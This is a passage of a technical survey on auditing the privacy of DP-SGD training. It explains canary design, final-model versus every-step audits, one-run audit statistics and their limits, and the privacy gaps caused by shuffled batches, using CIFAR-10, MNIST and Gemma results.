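The privacy proof for DP-SGD holds for any starting parameters, so an auditor may choose ones that make the attack easier. Annamalai and De Cristofaro trained a network without privacy on half of MNIST and used the result as the starting point for private training on the other half. For CIFAR-10, they first trained on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with more categories, and then on half of CIFAR-10. On MNIST, five passes of this pretraining cut the average size of the clipped gradients at the first private step from 1.00 to 0.51. This made the canary easier to detect, and the audited ε rose from 3.41 to 6.48.

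An attacker could realistically choose the starting parameters by publishing a model, since developers often download public models and fine-tune them on private data.

The size of the private dataset also mattered. These are the audited values at a proven ε of 10:

| Private training records | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.41 | 7.01 |
| 1,000 | 7.21 | 6.95 |
| Full set (30,000 or 25,000) | 6.48 | 4.96 |

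Sampling error accounts for much of the gap between these values and 10. At δ = 10⁻⁵, an ε of 10 corresponds to μ = 2. If the true ε were exactly 10 and the attack were perfect, a threshold halfway between the two groups of scores would give error rates of about 16%. With 100 models on each side, the upper confidence limits on those rates would be about 25%, which gives μ = 1.37, or an audited ε of about 6.3. Picking the best threshold afterwards, as Annamalai and De Cristofaro did, would probably raise this to a little over 7. The values for the small datasets are therefore about what a perfect attack would produce with so few models. Only the 4.96 on the full CIFAR-10 set is clearly lower.

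Their audits were also looser when the clipping norm C was 10 instead of 1. The noise grows with C, but few gradients are as long as 10, so the noise hides a natural canary. It also hides the useful signal from the other examples, and at a proven ε of 1 the accuracy on MNIST fell from 97.2% to 85.6%. They suggest that a tighter bound might be provable in this setting for attackers who see only the final model.

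The tightest results came from a simpler task. Annamalai and De Cristofaro took an image network pretrained on public data and privately trained only its last layer on CIFAR-10. At a proven ε of 10, their results section gives an audited ε of 9.33 and their introduction gives 8.30. Ordinary starting parameters did almost as well on this task, with 9.19 or 7.69 depending on the section. They also lost less to sampling error because they used 1,000 models instead of 200.

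### Gradients chosen before training

Cebere and colleagues chose the gradients before training, so they did not need to design an example that would produce them. Their auditor picks one parameter, inserts a gradient of length C along it, and after training checks how far that parameter has moved from its starting value.

With the canary in every step, this audit matched the proven ε for two CIFAR-10 networks. As in the every-step audits, a single parameter is enough in a large network because the ordinary gradients barely change it. On a network with only 68 parameters, trained on housing data, a randomly chosen parameter no longer worked well, but the audit became nearly tight again when the auditor simulated the training beforehand and picked the parameter that moved least. Cebere and colleagues conclude that hiding the intermediate models gives no extra privacy to a record that takes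 part in every step.

When they inserted the canary less often, the audited ε fell below the proven ε, and it fell further as the canary became rarer. They trained for 1,250 steps with the canary in every fifth step, and for 6,250 steps with it in every twenty-fifth. The auditor knew which steps contained the canary, so the proven ε in both cases was the same as for 250 steps with the canary in all of them.

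A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the other gradients don't react to the canary. Then n insertions move the parameter by nC in total, while the noise builds up over all kn steps, where k is the spacing between insertions. The separation is

μ = nC / (σC√(kn)) = √n / (σ√k),

which is smaller by a factor of √k than if the auditor had seen every step. With a proven ε of 10, the final model would reveal about 3.9 at k = 5 and 1.6 at k = 25.

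The proof can't count this extra noise toward the privacy guarantee, because the canary might change the gradients of other examples. Its first appearance could move the model to a point where ordinary examples push it further in a direction that reveals the canary was used. Whether hiding the intermediate models helps protect a subsampled record depends on how likely this effect is.

### When the theory says hiding helps

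For convex losses, hiding the intermediate models often improves privacy. A short enough gradient step on a smooth convex loss never moves two models further apart, and each step adds fresh noise, so the difference made by an early canary fades. Ye and Shokri, in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)* (2022), and Altschuler and Talwar, in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022), used this effect to prove privacy bounds that level off as training continues.

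The fading is easy to calculate for a linear loss, whose gradient is the same everywhere. With σ = 1, a canary that takes part only in the first step has μ = 1 immediately afterwards, or ε of about 4.4. After 25 steps the accumulated noise is five times as large, so μ is 0.2 and ε is about 0.7.

If the canary is used repeatedly, a convex loss alone does not guarantee that the final model leaks less than the full sequence of steps. When every batch contains the whole dataset and the loss is linear, the canary can shift the final model by TC over T steps, while the accumulated noise has standard deviation σC√T. This gives μ = √T/σ, exactly the value that the standard analysis gives for an attacker who sees every step. Proofs that the privacy loss levels off as T grows also need a condition that pulls the models trained with and without the canary back together, such as strong convexity (a loss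 that curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount) or a limit on how far the parameters can move, and this example has neither.

This bears on the starting-parameter audits, which used the whole dataset at every step. Steinke and colleagues spell out the linear example and conclude that, without subsampling, the worst-case guarantee is the same whether or not the intermediate models are public. So no general proof could have given a smaller ε for Annamalai and De Cristofaro's final-model attacker. If their audit fell short of ε = 10, the reason was the particular data and network, the attack, or the number of models. Their last-layer audit also had a convex loss, because training a single layer this way amounts to logistic regression, yet it came close to the bound.

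Neural networks have non-convex losses, for which hiding the intermediate models gives no privacy benefit in the worst case with subsampling. Annamalai constructed such a loss in *It's Our Loss* (2024), and Cebere and colleagues independently reached a similar result using a one-parameter model. In their construction, the canary appears only in the first step. In later steps, the other examples' gradients all take their maximum size, in one direction if the parameter is above C/2 and in the opposite direction if it is below. Because C/2 is the best threshold for guessing whether the first step included the canary, the direction of these gradients matches the best guess, and the later steps preserve that guess in the final model.

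Whether this works depends on the batch size. A batch of B examples can move the parameter by up to BC before averaging, while the noise has a standard deviation of σC. When B was large relative to σ, the final model revealed as much as the first step had, and the audit was tight after 25 steps. When B was small, noise destroyed part of the evidence and the audited ε settled at a lower level, but did not fall to zero as it does for a linear loss. Cebere and colleagues take this as evidence that hiding the intermediate models can help in non-convex training with small batches, though less than in convex training. They think Annamalai's construction misses the effect because it implicitly assumes a large batch.

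Their experiments used batches of 1 to 16 with σ of 1 or 8. Practical batches are far larger relative to the noise, so in theory the construction's requirement is easy to meet. The CIFAR-10 models in the every-step audits, for example, used batches of about 4,096 with σ = 2.62. But all the other examples must also react to the canary in the most revealing way possible, and nothing suggests that CIFAR-10 images do. Cebere and colleagues think it unlikely that a real canary could steer the other gradients this well.

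Asoodeh and Diaz proved in 2023 that the privacy loss can level off even when the training loss is non-convex, if training confines the parameters to a bounded region or shrinks them strongly enough at each step. Cebere and colleagues consider these conditions unrealistic for large networks.

### The last-iterate heuristic

Steinke and colleagues asked what ε would be if the loss were linear, and proposed using the answer as an estimate for real networks. With a linear loss, the canary's gradient never changes and the other gradients don't react to it, so only the number of steps that include the canary matters. With C = 1, the attacker must distinguish

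with the canary: Binomial(T, q) + N(0, σ²T)

without the canary: N(0, σ²T),

where Binomial(T, q) is the number of steps, out of T, that happen to include it. A computer can calculate the exact ε for this pair in moments, before any training.

The estimate falls furthest below the standard bound when the canary rarely takes part and the noise is small. With 100 steps, q = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, the canary joins one step on average. An attacker who sees every step can look for a jump of two standard deviations in one of 100 readings, while one who sees only the sum has to find a shift of 1 in noise with a standard deviation of 5.

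Steinke and colleagues chose a linear loss because current attacks work best when the canary's gradient is constant and independent of the others. They tested the heuristic on CIFAR-10 models with about 79% accuracy, training 512 models with the canary and 512 without for each audit. When the other examples were real photographs, inserting a gradient worked poorly. Inserting a mislabelled image is usually the weaker attack, but it worked better here because it never relied on intermediate models. It worked better still when the other examples were blank images. When the auditors inserted a gradient and the other examples had zero gradients, training took so little compute that they could repeat it 100,000 times with the canary and 100,000 times without. The audited ε then came close to the heuristic except in very short runs. None of these audits gave an ε above the heuristic.

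They then varied the batch size and adjusted the noise to keep the heuristic roughly constant:

| Batch size | Proven ε | Heuristic ε | Audited ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 8 | 6.34 | 1.7 | 79.5% |
| 512 | 12 | 7.0 | 1.8 | 79.9% |
| 256 | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 | 78.2% |

The audited ε stayed flat while the proven ε nearly doubled, the same pattern as in their Gemma 2 experiments. The level of leakage is less clear, since the audits recovered only about a quarter of the heuristic value. Sampling error doesn't explain the gap, because if the true ε were 6.34, a perfect attack with 512 models on each side would typically give an audited ε of about 5. Either real training leaks considerably less than the linear case or the attack misses most of the leakage, and we can't tell which from the table.

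The heuristic can also underestimate ε, as Steinke and colleagues showed with counterexamples. The mildest uses a regulariser, an extra term in the loss that shrinks the parameters at every step. With three steps, q = 0.1 and σ = 1, the heuristic gives an ε of 2.222, but a regulariser that halves the parameter at each step raises the true value to 2.274. In the other settings they tried, the true value exceeded the heuristic by at most 3%.

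The heuristic fails in artificial cases where the final model records every earlier step. In one of them, the model has one parameter for each training step, and the canary changes only the parameter for the current step. At the next step, the other examples' gradients depend on that parameter's value. They replace it with a number that records whether the canary seemed to be there and is too large for later noise to erase. They also cancel any noise on the parameters for later steps. The audited ε matched the standard bound. A theorem based on the heuristic would therefore need some condition on the data or the network, and nobody has yet found a condition that covers ordinary deep learning.

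### A filter that hides the canary

In August 2026, Modi and colleagues added a filter to DP-SGD. It scores every record, usually by the largest entry in its gradient, and after each pass through the data it permanently drops the five highest-scoring records in each class. Over 100 passes, this removes 8.3% of MNIST and 10% of CIFAR-10.

The proven ε still holds because each score depends only on the record itself and the current model, which is already private. Suppose three records have scores 5, 3 and 1, and a neighbouring dataset also contains a canary with score 9. Dropping the top record from each leaves {3, 1} and {5, 3, 1}. The remaining sets still differ by one record, so the usual step-by-step analysis applies.

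On MNIST, with a proven ε of 10 and a blank image as the canary, the filter reduced the audited ε from 3.71 to 0 and test accuracy from 98.64% to 97.89%. With 1,000 models instead of 400, the audited ε fell from 4.01 to 0.09. The filter also reduced the audited ε from 3.46 to 0 for ClipBKD and from 2.45 to 0.69 for a mislabelled image. It worked less well on Purchase, the shopping dataset, where the audited ε was still about 1 at a proven ε of 10.

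Modi and colleagues leave open whether the filtered algorithm leaks less or current audits fail to detect the leakage. Some evidence favors lower leakage. The filter usually removes a strong canary early in training, and a record removed after a few passes has little influence on a model that trains for 100. Modi and colleagues also tried to design an image to evade the filter. Their best attempts lasted about 17 passes on average, and the one they audited in full gave an ε of 0 with the filter on.

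In the example with scores 9, 5, 3 and 1, filtering removes the canary from both datasets, but they still differ, now in the record with score 5. An audit that measures the model's error on the canary may miss this difference. Modi and colleagues checked for this by computing an audited ε for each of the other MNIST training records. None came near the value the canary had without the filter, and the largest dropped to zero on fresh models. These results are reassuring, but the displaced record may change from run to run, and a test of one record at a time could miss it.

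Attacks through gradients did get past the filter. Modi and colleagues inserted 500 identical gradients, each just small enough to avoid removal, and measured a group ε of 27.26 both with and without the filter. In another attack, they inserted 500 gradients in one direction and 600 slightly smaller ones in the opposite direction, so that the two sets cancelled. Without the filter, the group ε was 4.43. The filter removed the larger gradients, which left the smaller ones uncancelled and raised the group ε to 27.26. These values describe the leakage of hundreds of records together, so they don't contradict a proven ε of 10 for one record. Modi and colleagues couldn't reproduce the cancelling attack with ordinary inputs because they couldn't control the size of the gradients.

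Both explanations are probably partly right. The filter plausibly reduces leakage for an unusual record among ordinary ones. But the formal guarantee also covers datasets that an attacker fills with even more unusual records. The filter would remove those first and leave the canary in training, so there is no obvious reason for the true ε to be lower.

### Language models

Auditors of language models have less experience. In their Gemma 2 experiments, Steinke and colleagues made canaries from tokens (word fragments) that never appeared in the training dialogues, and compared the model's internal entries for those tokens before and after training. The audited ε of about 2 was far below the heuristic value of 6, but they trained only 128 models with and without canaries. If that means 128 on each side and the trade-off curve is roughly Gaussian, a perfect attack on a model with a true ε of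 6 would typically give an audited ε of about 3.4. They left the design of better canaries to future research.

The design of the canaries can decide the result. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) showed this with a newer model, Gemma 3, in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*. They made canaries by asking the model to write emails in the style of the training data at a high temperature, which makes improbable words more likely. These emails are odd enough to stand out but close enough to normal language for the model to learn. They compared them with five other kinds of canary: random tokens, real emails, real openings with generated endings, rare token pairs, and filled-in templates of personal details.

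In one experiment, they used DP-SGD to fine-tune the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on the public Enron email archive. They planted 3,000 canaries once each, held back another 3,000 for comparison, and estimated μ from how much training raised the probability of each text. The noise multiplier was 2⁻⁸, or about 0.004. The proven μ was about 13,000, or about 570 under the more realistic assumption that each record took part five times. Both values are too large to be useful guarantees, so the audit was the only meaningful evidence about leakage.

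Mitchell and colleagues treated an estimated μ above 1.35 as a concern, since an attacker could then detect 75% of the canaries at a 25% false alarm rate. Only their generated canaries produced an estimate above that threshold. An auditor who used any of the other five kinds might therefore have approved a noise level that Mitchell and colleagues consider unsafe.

Their results also give some support to the view that DP-SGD protects more than its proof guarantees. In a comparison after about 1,300 steps, this tiny amount of noise lowered the estimated μ to below 1.35 for every kind of canary except those generated at moderate temperatures. The proven μ was still in the thousands, so the guarantee did not capture this effect of the noise. The noise also reduced accuracy, since the model needed about twice as many steps to fit the emails equally well.

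The fine-tuning method affects which canaries a language model memorises. Many developers use LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. In tests without differential privacy, Mitchell and colleagues found that models trained with the smallest LoRA configurations learned mainly canaries that resembled the model's normal output, while fully fine-tuned models could memorise even random tokens. An audit that uses random tokens and finds no violation may therefore show only that the added parameters were too few to memorise them. Realistic private text, which is easier to learn, could still leak.

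Another kind of test gives the model the beginning of a training document and checks whether it produces the rest. Mitchell and colleagues supplied 50 tokens and compared the next 10 with the original. They describe this as harder than guessing whether a known text was in the training data, since a model can fail to recite a document and still assign it a higher probability than a similar document it never saw. In their non-private models, recitation worked best for canaries generated at moderate temperatures, and detection for more random ones. Finding no recitation is some reassurance that a model won't print someone's emails, but much weaker evidence that an attacker who already has an email couldn't tell that the company trained on it. Differential privacy limits both risks.

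## Audits that use a single training run

Few developers can afford to train a model hundreds of times to audit it, and nobody does so with a large language model. Auditors instead plant many canaries in one run, as Mitchell and colleagues did with Gemma 3, and treat each canary as a separate trial. For several years they had no proof that this was valid, because the usual confidence intervals assume independent trials, and the result for one canary can depend on the others that share its model. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, proved that a single run can give a valid lower bound on ε if the auditor decides at random which canaries to include.

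### One coin flip for each canary

The auditor prepares m canaries and flips a fair coin for each, adding the canary to the training data only if the coin lands heads. The ordinary training examples are always included. After one training run, the auditor gives each canary a score that should be higher if the canary was included. If the auditor can see every step, the score is the dot product of the model's update and the canary's clipped gradient, summed over all steps. If the auditor can see only the final model, the score is how much training lowered the model's error on the canary.

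The auditor then guesses "in" for the highest scores and "out" for the lowest, and abstains on the rest, where guesses would be little better than chance. The auditor records the number of guesses, r, and how many were correct.

Suppose for now that δ = 0. If the program satisfies the claimed ε, a guess about one coin is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), as in the earlier example of Alice's record. Steinke and colleagues proved that the probability of getting at least v of the r guesses right is no more than the probability that a binomial variable with r trials and that success probability is at least v. If this binomial probability is 5% or less for the observed v, the auditor rejects the claim. The audited ε is the largest value that the auditor can reject. With 90 correct guesses out of 100, the raw success rate corresponds to ε = ln 9 ≈ 2.2, and the audited ε is about 1.6.

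The proof considers the canaries one at a time, given the trained model and whether each earlier canary was included. Before training, the next canary was equally likely to be in or out. Under differential privacy, this model is at most e^ε times as probable in one case as in the other, so by Bayes' rule the auditor's guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). This limit holds whichever earlier canaries were included, so the trials need not be independent. Treating all m canaries as one group would give a useless bound, because their combined ε can be m times as large.

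*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) identifies random assignment of canaries, such as by coin flip, as the key assumption behind both one-run and many-run audits. If a developer picked the included canaries by hand, an auditor might guess them from the pattern of the choices, even if the model leaked nothing.

With m canaries, a positive δ adds at most 2mδ to the binomial probability. For 5,000 canaries and δ = 10⁻⁵, this addition is at most 0.1 and usually much smaller.

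### Results on DP-SGD

Steinke and colleagues audited a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with access to every training step. They inserted 5,000 gradient canaries, each on its own parameter. At proven ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the audited ε was 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5, respectively. The audit used the same run that produced the model, and the canaries lowered accuracy only slightly, from 78% to 76% at ε = 8.

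These bounds are looser than those of the 2023 audits by Nasr and colleagues, but the one-run audit also tests subsampling. The program samples the canaries at the normal rate, and the scores cover the whole run, so a fault in the sampling rate would affect the scores.

Steinke and colleagues tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best result without correcting for the choice, much like auditors who pick the best of many thresholds. They also proved a version of their theorem that lets the auditor choose the number of guesses after seeing the scores.

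With access to only the final model, the audit was much weaker. The auditor could insert only images as canaries, and adding more helped only up to a point. Too few canaries gave too few observations for a useful bound, but the model apparently could not memorise a large number of them. Ordinary training data weakened the audit further, although it had made no difference when the auditor had access to every step. As with other final-model audits, Steinke and colleagues could not tell whether the proof was loose for this attacker or the attack was too weak.

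Better canaries have helped somewhat. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) compared two kinds of specially designed canary with random and mislabelled images, also on CIFAR-10. At a proven ε of 10, both designs gave clearly higher bounds than the other two, but at a proven ε of 1, every kind of canary gave a bound near zero. The bounds also varied a lot between runs. In one comparison at a proven ε of 10, they averaged 0.72 and 0.98, each with a spread of about 0.4, so an auditor who trains only once could get a bound well above or below the average.

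### The ceiling on a one-run audit

Like a many-run audit, a one-run audit has a largest ε that it can report even if the attack never errs. Suppose all r guesses are correct and δ = 0. The binomial probability of this result is (e^ε/(1 + e^ε))^r. Setting it equal to 5% and solving for ε gives

ε = −ln(0.05^(−1/r) − 1),

which is close to ln(r/3) when r is large.

| Guesses, all correct | Largest audited ε at 95% confidence |
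|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 |
| 5,000 | 7.4 |
| 10,000 | 8.1 |

Refuting a claimed ε of 8 takes about 8,900 guesses, all of them correct. This requires far less computation than the equivalent many-run audit, which trains about 22,000 models, but it needs more canaries than many audits use. With 5,000 canaries, the method of Steinke and colleagues cannot give a lower bound on ε above 7.4, so it cannot refute a claim of ε = 8 even if the program adds no noise. The audits of planted faults described earlier used 5,000 canaries and a claimed ε of 8, so it could not have detected any of those faults.

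*Early Discoveries of Algorithm II* (Kulkarni, 2026) reports that a program passed an audit with all its noise removed. Kulkarni built a system of AI agents that designs algorithms, proves their guarantees and writes the code. One of the resulting programs extracts common phrases from private text under differential privacy. When the agents audited a version without noise, all 100 of the audit's guesses about canaries were correct, from a pool of 200. But the test against the claimed ε of 4 gave a p-value of 0.168, well above the 5% threshold for reporting a violation.

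At ε = 4, a guess can be right with probability up to 0.982, and 0.982^100 is 0.163. The correction for δ presumably accounts for the rest. A program that satisfied the claim could therefore have produced a perfect score about one time in six. With δ = 0, 166 correct guesses would have been enough to reject the claim. The result comes from a phrase-extraction algorithm, but the test doesn't depend on the algorithm, so the same numbers would also have led an audit to find no violation in DP-SGD.

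Kulkarni also reports that the same test detected a violation. The agents had found an error in the published privacy proof of an algorithm for releasing items that users hold, and the audit confirmed that the algorithm's implementation broke the guarantee. The test can work well, but finding no violation means little unless the auditor reports the number of guesses.

### Why more canaries do not always help

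Inserting more canaries raises the ceiling by allowing more guesses, but the audited ε can still fall well below the true one, as Steinke and colleagues show in a simulation. They drew scores for 100,000 canaries from a normal distribution with standard deviation 2 and a mean of +1 if the canary was included or −1 if it was not. This corresponds to the Gaussian mechanism with μ = 1, so the true ε is 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The best audited ε was 2.675, from 1,439 correct guesses out of 1,510, with abstentions on all the other canaries.

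Making more guesses would have lowered the success rate by including less certain canaries, while making fewer would have increased the sampling error. Even without any correction, 1,439 correct guesses out of 1,510 corresponds to an ε of only 3.0, because the outputs that reveal the full ε of 4.38 are extremely rare.

The correction for δ also grows with the number of canaries. The theorem must cover an algorithm that has no failures 95% of the time and concentrates all its permitted failures in the other 5%, when it reveals many extra coins at once. In the simulated example, this multiplies the effect of δ by about 1,300, so δ = 10⁻⁵ could explain more than 1% of the correct guesses. Steinke and colleagues call such an algorithm pathological but see no obvious general way to exclude it. They conclude that their theorem cannot be improved much and that tighter audits need to use the structure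 of particular algorithms.

Turning scores into guesses also discards information. A canary with a score of 5 counts the same as one with a score of 3 if the auditor guesses "in" for both. We can estimate the loss for the CIFAR-10 models with a proven ε of 8. As calculated earlier, the scores with and without a canary are about 1.56 standard deviations apart. Suppose 2,500 canaries are in and 2,500 are out, and the auditor guesses only when a score is more than three standard deviations above the "out" average or more than three below the "in" average. The auditor then makes about 380 guesses, about 7 of them wrong. The raw ε is 4.0 and the audited ε is about 3.3. So even with the best possible score for each canary, this way of counting would give an audited ε less than half the proven one.

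Canaries can also obscure each other's effects, which Xiang, Wang and Wang (2025) call interference in *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission*. If a thousand canaries all push the same parameter, the auditor sees only their total plus one draw of noise. Differential privacy assumes an attacker who knows 999 of the coin flips and can subtract those canaries' contributions to look for the last one, but the auditor knows none of the flips. An auditor with access to every step can solve this problem by placing each gradient canary on its own parameter, but ordinary images all affect the same weights.

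### When one run can be tight

In *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2026) asked how close a one-run audit could come to the true ε with unlimited canaries and the best possible guesses. They proved that three things can keep it from reaching the true ε, and illustrated each with an algorithm that provides no privacy, so its true ε is infinite.

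- **Few exposed records.** An algorithm picks one record at random and publishes it. The auditor learns one coin and must guess the others blindly, so the share of correct guesses falls toward one half as the number of guesses grows.
- **Rare bad outputs.** An algorithm publishes its whole dataset 1% of the time and nothing otherwise. The best auditor is right 50.5% of the time on average, because a single run will probably show nothing.
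- **Interference.** An algorithm reports only whether an odd or even number of canaries took part. Anyone who knows all the coins but one can work out the last, but an auditor who knows none can do no better than chance.

Abstaining helps only with the first problem, by letting the auditor ignore canaries that the output does not expose. Keinan and colleagues proved that a one-run audit approaches the true ε if and only if, as the auditor adds canaries, the number exposed almost as much as ε allows keeps growing. These canaries must be exposed even to someone who doesn't know the other coins. Algorithms that treat each record separately meet this condition. A many-run audit with the right datasets and attack approaches the true ε for any algorithm, given enough runs.

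Their theorems assume δ = 0, but DP-SGD does not satisfy (ε, 0)-differential privacy for any finite ε. They expect the same obstacles to remain with a small δ and think a positive δ can only widen the gap.

Xiang and colleagues reached a related conclusion by treating each coin as a bit that the auditor tries to read through a noisy channel. They proved that interference between canaries always keeps the auditor's error rate above the best possible one, however good the attack. One run works well only if the algorithm draws at least as many independent noise values as there are canaries, and there are enough canaries for a confident estimate. For example, one run can test up to 10,000 canaries if the algorithm adds independent noise to each of 10,000 parameters. If it adds noise only to a single published total, the auditor can learn more about the noise only by doing more runs, not by adding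 canaries.

Even so, Keinan and colleagues found that putting more than one canary on the same parameter can improve an audit. They simulated DP-SGD with 1,000 parameters, 100 steps and a proven ε of 2, and always made 100 guesses. The audited ε averaged 0.49 with one canary per parameter and 0.62 with eight, but fell again with many more. The proof by Xiang and colleagues concerns the error rate over all the canaries. Sharing parameters raises that rate, but an auditor who can pick the 100 clearest cases out of 8,000 may still do better than one who picks them out of 1,000. The gain matters mainly for small models, since a network with millions of parameters can give each of thousands of canaries its own parameter.

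Keinan and colleagues also propose telling the auditor the true coin after each guess. Suppose two canaries share a parameter and the reading suggests that exactly one was included. Once the auditor learns one canary's coin, they can be almost certain of the other. The bound remains valid because the original proof already reveals the earlier coins before each new guess. In a simulation with one training step and no subsampling, the ordinary audit got worse beyond five canaries per parameter, while this adaptive version kept improving. Keinan and colleagues left a full test on DP-SGD for later work.

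### Getting more from the same run

Several methods get a higher bound by testing a whole trade-off curve instead of a single (ε, δ) pair. In the simulated Gaussian example, an auditor who guessed every coin would be right about 69% of the time. Without further assumptions, this supports an ε of only about 0.8. If the auditor assumes that the curve is Gaussian, as in the extrapolation described earlier, 69% corresponds to μ = 1 and an ε of about 4.4.

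Xiang and colleagues used a trade-off curve in this way. Their audit was almost tight when they added Gaussian noise directly to a list of numbers, unlike the earlier one-run method. For randomised response, a simple algorithm that flips each person's answer with a fixed probability, it needed about a tenth as many canaries as the earlier method. On DP-SGD it beat the earlier method in every setting tested, most clearly with 1,000 canaries. With 10,000 canaries, it still fell short of the proven ε. Its confidence calculation assumes that the canaries do not interfere with one another.

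In *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025), Saeed Mahloujifar, Luca Melis and Kamalika Chaudhuri also replaced the single (ε, δ) pair with a trade-off curve. They added order statistics, which describe how the largest, second-largest and later values in a sample behave, to work out how accurate the most confident guesses should be for a given number of canaries. With 1,000 guesses, accuracy rose as canaries were added. The method of Steinke and colleagues returned no meaningful result when there were very many canaries, probably because its correction for δ grows with the number of canaries. In one test, the new method rejected a false claim despite 10 wrong guesses, while the older one did not. The new method also benefited from releasing more guesses, though Mahloujifar and colleagues warn against including random ones.

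Some examples are easier to fit than others, whether or not the model trained on them. An auditor with many runs can measure this difficulty for each example, but Steinke and colleagues point out that an auditor with one run cannot easily do so. Terrance Liu and colleagues improved the attack with quantile regression, which can predict a separate threshold for each example. Better attacks matter most when the auditor sees only the final model, because with gradient canaries and access to every step, the scores already contain nearly all the available evidence.

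Kutta and colleagues combined one-run auditing with their sequential test. They placed gradient canaries on separate parameters and fed the scores from each step into the test, so that the audit could stop before training finished if the violation was large.

### Three methods on the same correct code

*Let's Ask Gauss* compared three one-run methods on a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 for 2,500 steps with 5,000 canaries. The auditor had access to every step. The code was correct, the proven ε was 8, and all the bounds are at 95% confidence.

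| Method | Audited ε |
|---|---|
| Count correct guesses (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski) | 3.330 |
| Test guesses against a trade-off curve (Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri) | 4.697 |
| Fit Gaussian curves to the scores (*Let's Ask Gauss*) | 6.651 |

None of the three audits finds a violation, but they recover 42%, 59% and 83% of the proven ε. The result of 3.3 matches the estimate above for a perfect attack with the counting method. An auditor who saw only this result might conclude that the model leaks much less than the proof allows, even though the statistics alone can explain the gap.

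The Gaussian method estimates the mean and standard deviation of the scores separately for canaries that were in the training data and those that were left out, without guessing which ones were included. It then builds a 95% confidence region for these four numbers and calculates ε for every pair of Gaussians in the region. The audited ε is the smallest of these values. The method doesn't search for a threshold, so it avoids the correction for trying many thresholds that lowers the other two methods' bounds.

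The Gaussian method also needs fewer canaries, giving a tighter bound with 100 than the other two methods did with nearly 2,500. All three bounds changed little beyond 1,000 canaries, so adding more would not have closed the gap between them. Across the privacy levels tested, the Gaussian method's bound was between 63% and 84% of the proven ε.

The bound is valid only if each score is the canary's own signal plus noise, as in the statistical model described earlier, and the scores behave like independent draws from two normal distributions. These assumptions are reasonable when correct code adds independent noise to each parameter, but they would fail if the canaries shared noise or interfered with each other.

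For correct DP-SGD, the scores of excluded canaries are exactly Gaussian if the other examples contribute nothing. The scores of included canaries are only approximately Gaussian, because each canary takes part in a random number of steps. For the settings in this experiment, *Let's Ask Gauss* estimates the approximation's error in the cumulative distribution at about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸, more than 400 times smaller than δ. Most Gaussian extrapolations have weaker support, but this estimate applies only to correct training with these settings, not to faulty code whose scores might have another shape.

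The experiments estimate the confidence region by resampling the scores, which adds a further approximation because the region's 95% confidence level is exact only in the limit of many canaries. A looser version, which uses standard intervals for each mean and standard deviation, is valid for any number of canaries if the scores are Gaussian.

As with other Gaussian extrapolations, the rare scores that determine ε will almost never appear in an audit of this size. An auditor can check that the middle of each curve looks Gaussian, but has to rely on the theory for the shape of the tails.

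## Faults that a statistical audit of DP-SGD does not test for

A developer's privacy claim usually covers more than the program, data and settings that an audit tested. Even a tight audit leaves part of the claim untested if the deployed code forms batches differently from the audited code, or if the developer chose the learning rate using the private data.

### Shuffled batches

Developers who shuffle the data instead of using Poisson subsampling usually do so for speed. Batches of equal size run faster on graphics processors, and Poisson subsampling needs random access to the whole dataset, which is slow when the data do not fit in memory. Chua, Kumar and colleagues write in *Scalable DP-SGD* (2024) that it has become common to train with shuffled batches but report the ε proved for Poisson subsampling.

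Suppose a training set has 10,000 records and one pass through it takes 100 steps. Under Poisson subsampling at a rate of 1%, a given record is left out of the whole pass 37% of the time, used once 37% of the time, and used more than once 26% of the time. If the data is instead shuffled and split into batches of 100, the record is used exactly once. Shuffling also makes the batches depend on one another, because the batch that holds the record has room for only 99 others.

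An attacker can exploit shuffled batches of fixed size. Let the clipping norm C and the noise multiplier σ both be 1, and suppose that, at one parameter, the canary's gradient is +1 and every other record's is −1. The 99 batches without the canary each sum to −100, and the batch with it sums to −98, or −99 if a blank record replaces the canary. The attacker sees all 100 sums with noise added and guesses "in" if any of them is above −94.1. This happens in about 48 of every million runs with the canary and 0.7 with the blank. At δ = 10⁻⁵, those rates imply an ε of at least 4.1. The proven ε for Poisson subsampling with the same noise and sampling rate is 0.73.

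Chua and colleagues first proved lower bounds of this kind for a single pass through the data. *Scalable DP-SGD* extended them to many passes, both for programs that shuffle once and for those that reshuffle before each pass. The gaps are largest when σ is small. Nobody has a tight upper bound for shuffling, so a developer who shuffles cannot look up the correct ε. Chua and colleagues recommend going back to Poisson subsampling. They generated the batches on many machines in parallel, padded small batches with zero-weight records, and trimmed the rare batches that were too large. For the same σ, the models were about as accurate as those trained with shuffling.

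Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, measured the gap by auditing. They simulated the case above a billion times and got an audited ε of 4.01. They then audited 101 combinations of noise, batch size and training length from two published projects, one on image classifiers and one on language models. The image-classifier paper says that the project shuffled the data and reported the Poisson ε. The language-model paper doesn't mention shuffling, but its code uses PyTorch's default data loader, which shuffles. The audited ε exceeded the reported one in two thirds of the settings. The table gives the largest gap for each dataset.

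| Dataset | Reported ε | Audited ε | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 6.24 | 6.39 | 1.02 |
| Places-365 (photographs of scenes) | 7.53 | 13.54 | 1.80 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 3.00 | 9.80 | 3.27 |
| QNLI (questions and answers) | 3.00 | 10.60 | 3.53 |
| Persona-Chat (dialogues) | 2.99 | 11.08 | 3.70 |
| MNLI (pairs of sentences) | 3.00 | 12.73 | 4.25 |

These audits replaced the gradients with fixed numbers, chosen so that every other record's gradient opposes the canary's, and ran the resulting simulation ten million times. The reported ε is supposed to hold for such data too, so the violations they found show that the claims are false. The audits did not attack the published models, so they do not measure how much those models leak to a realistic attacker.

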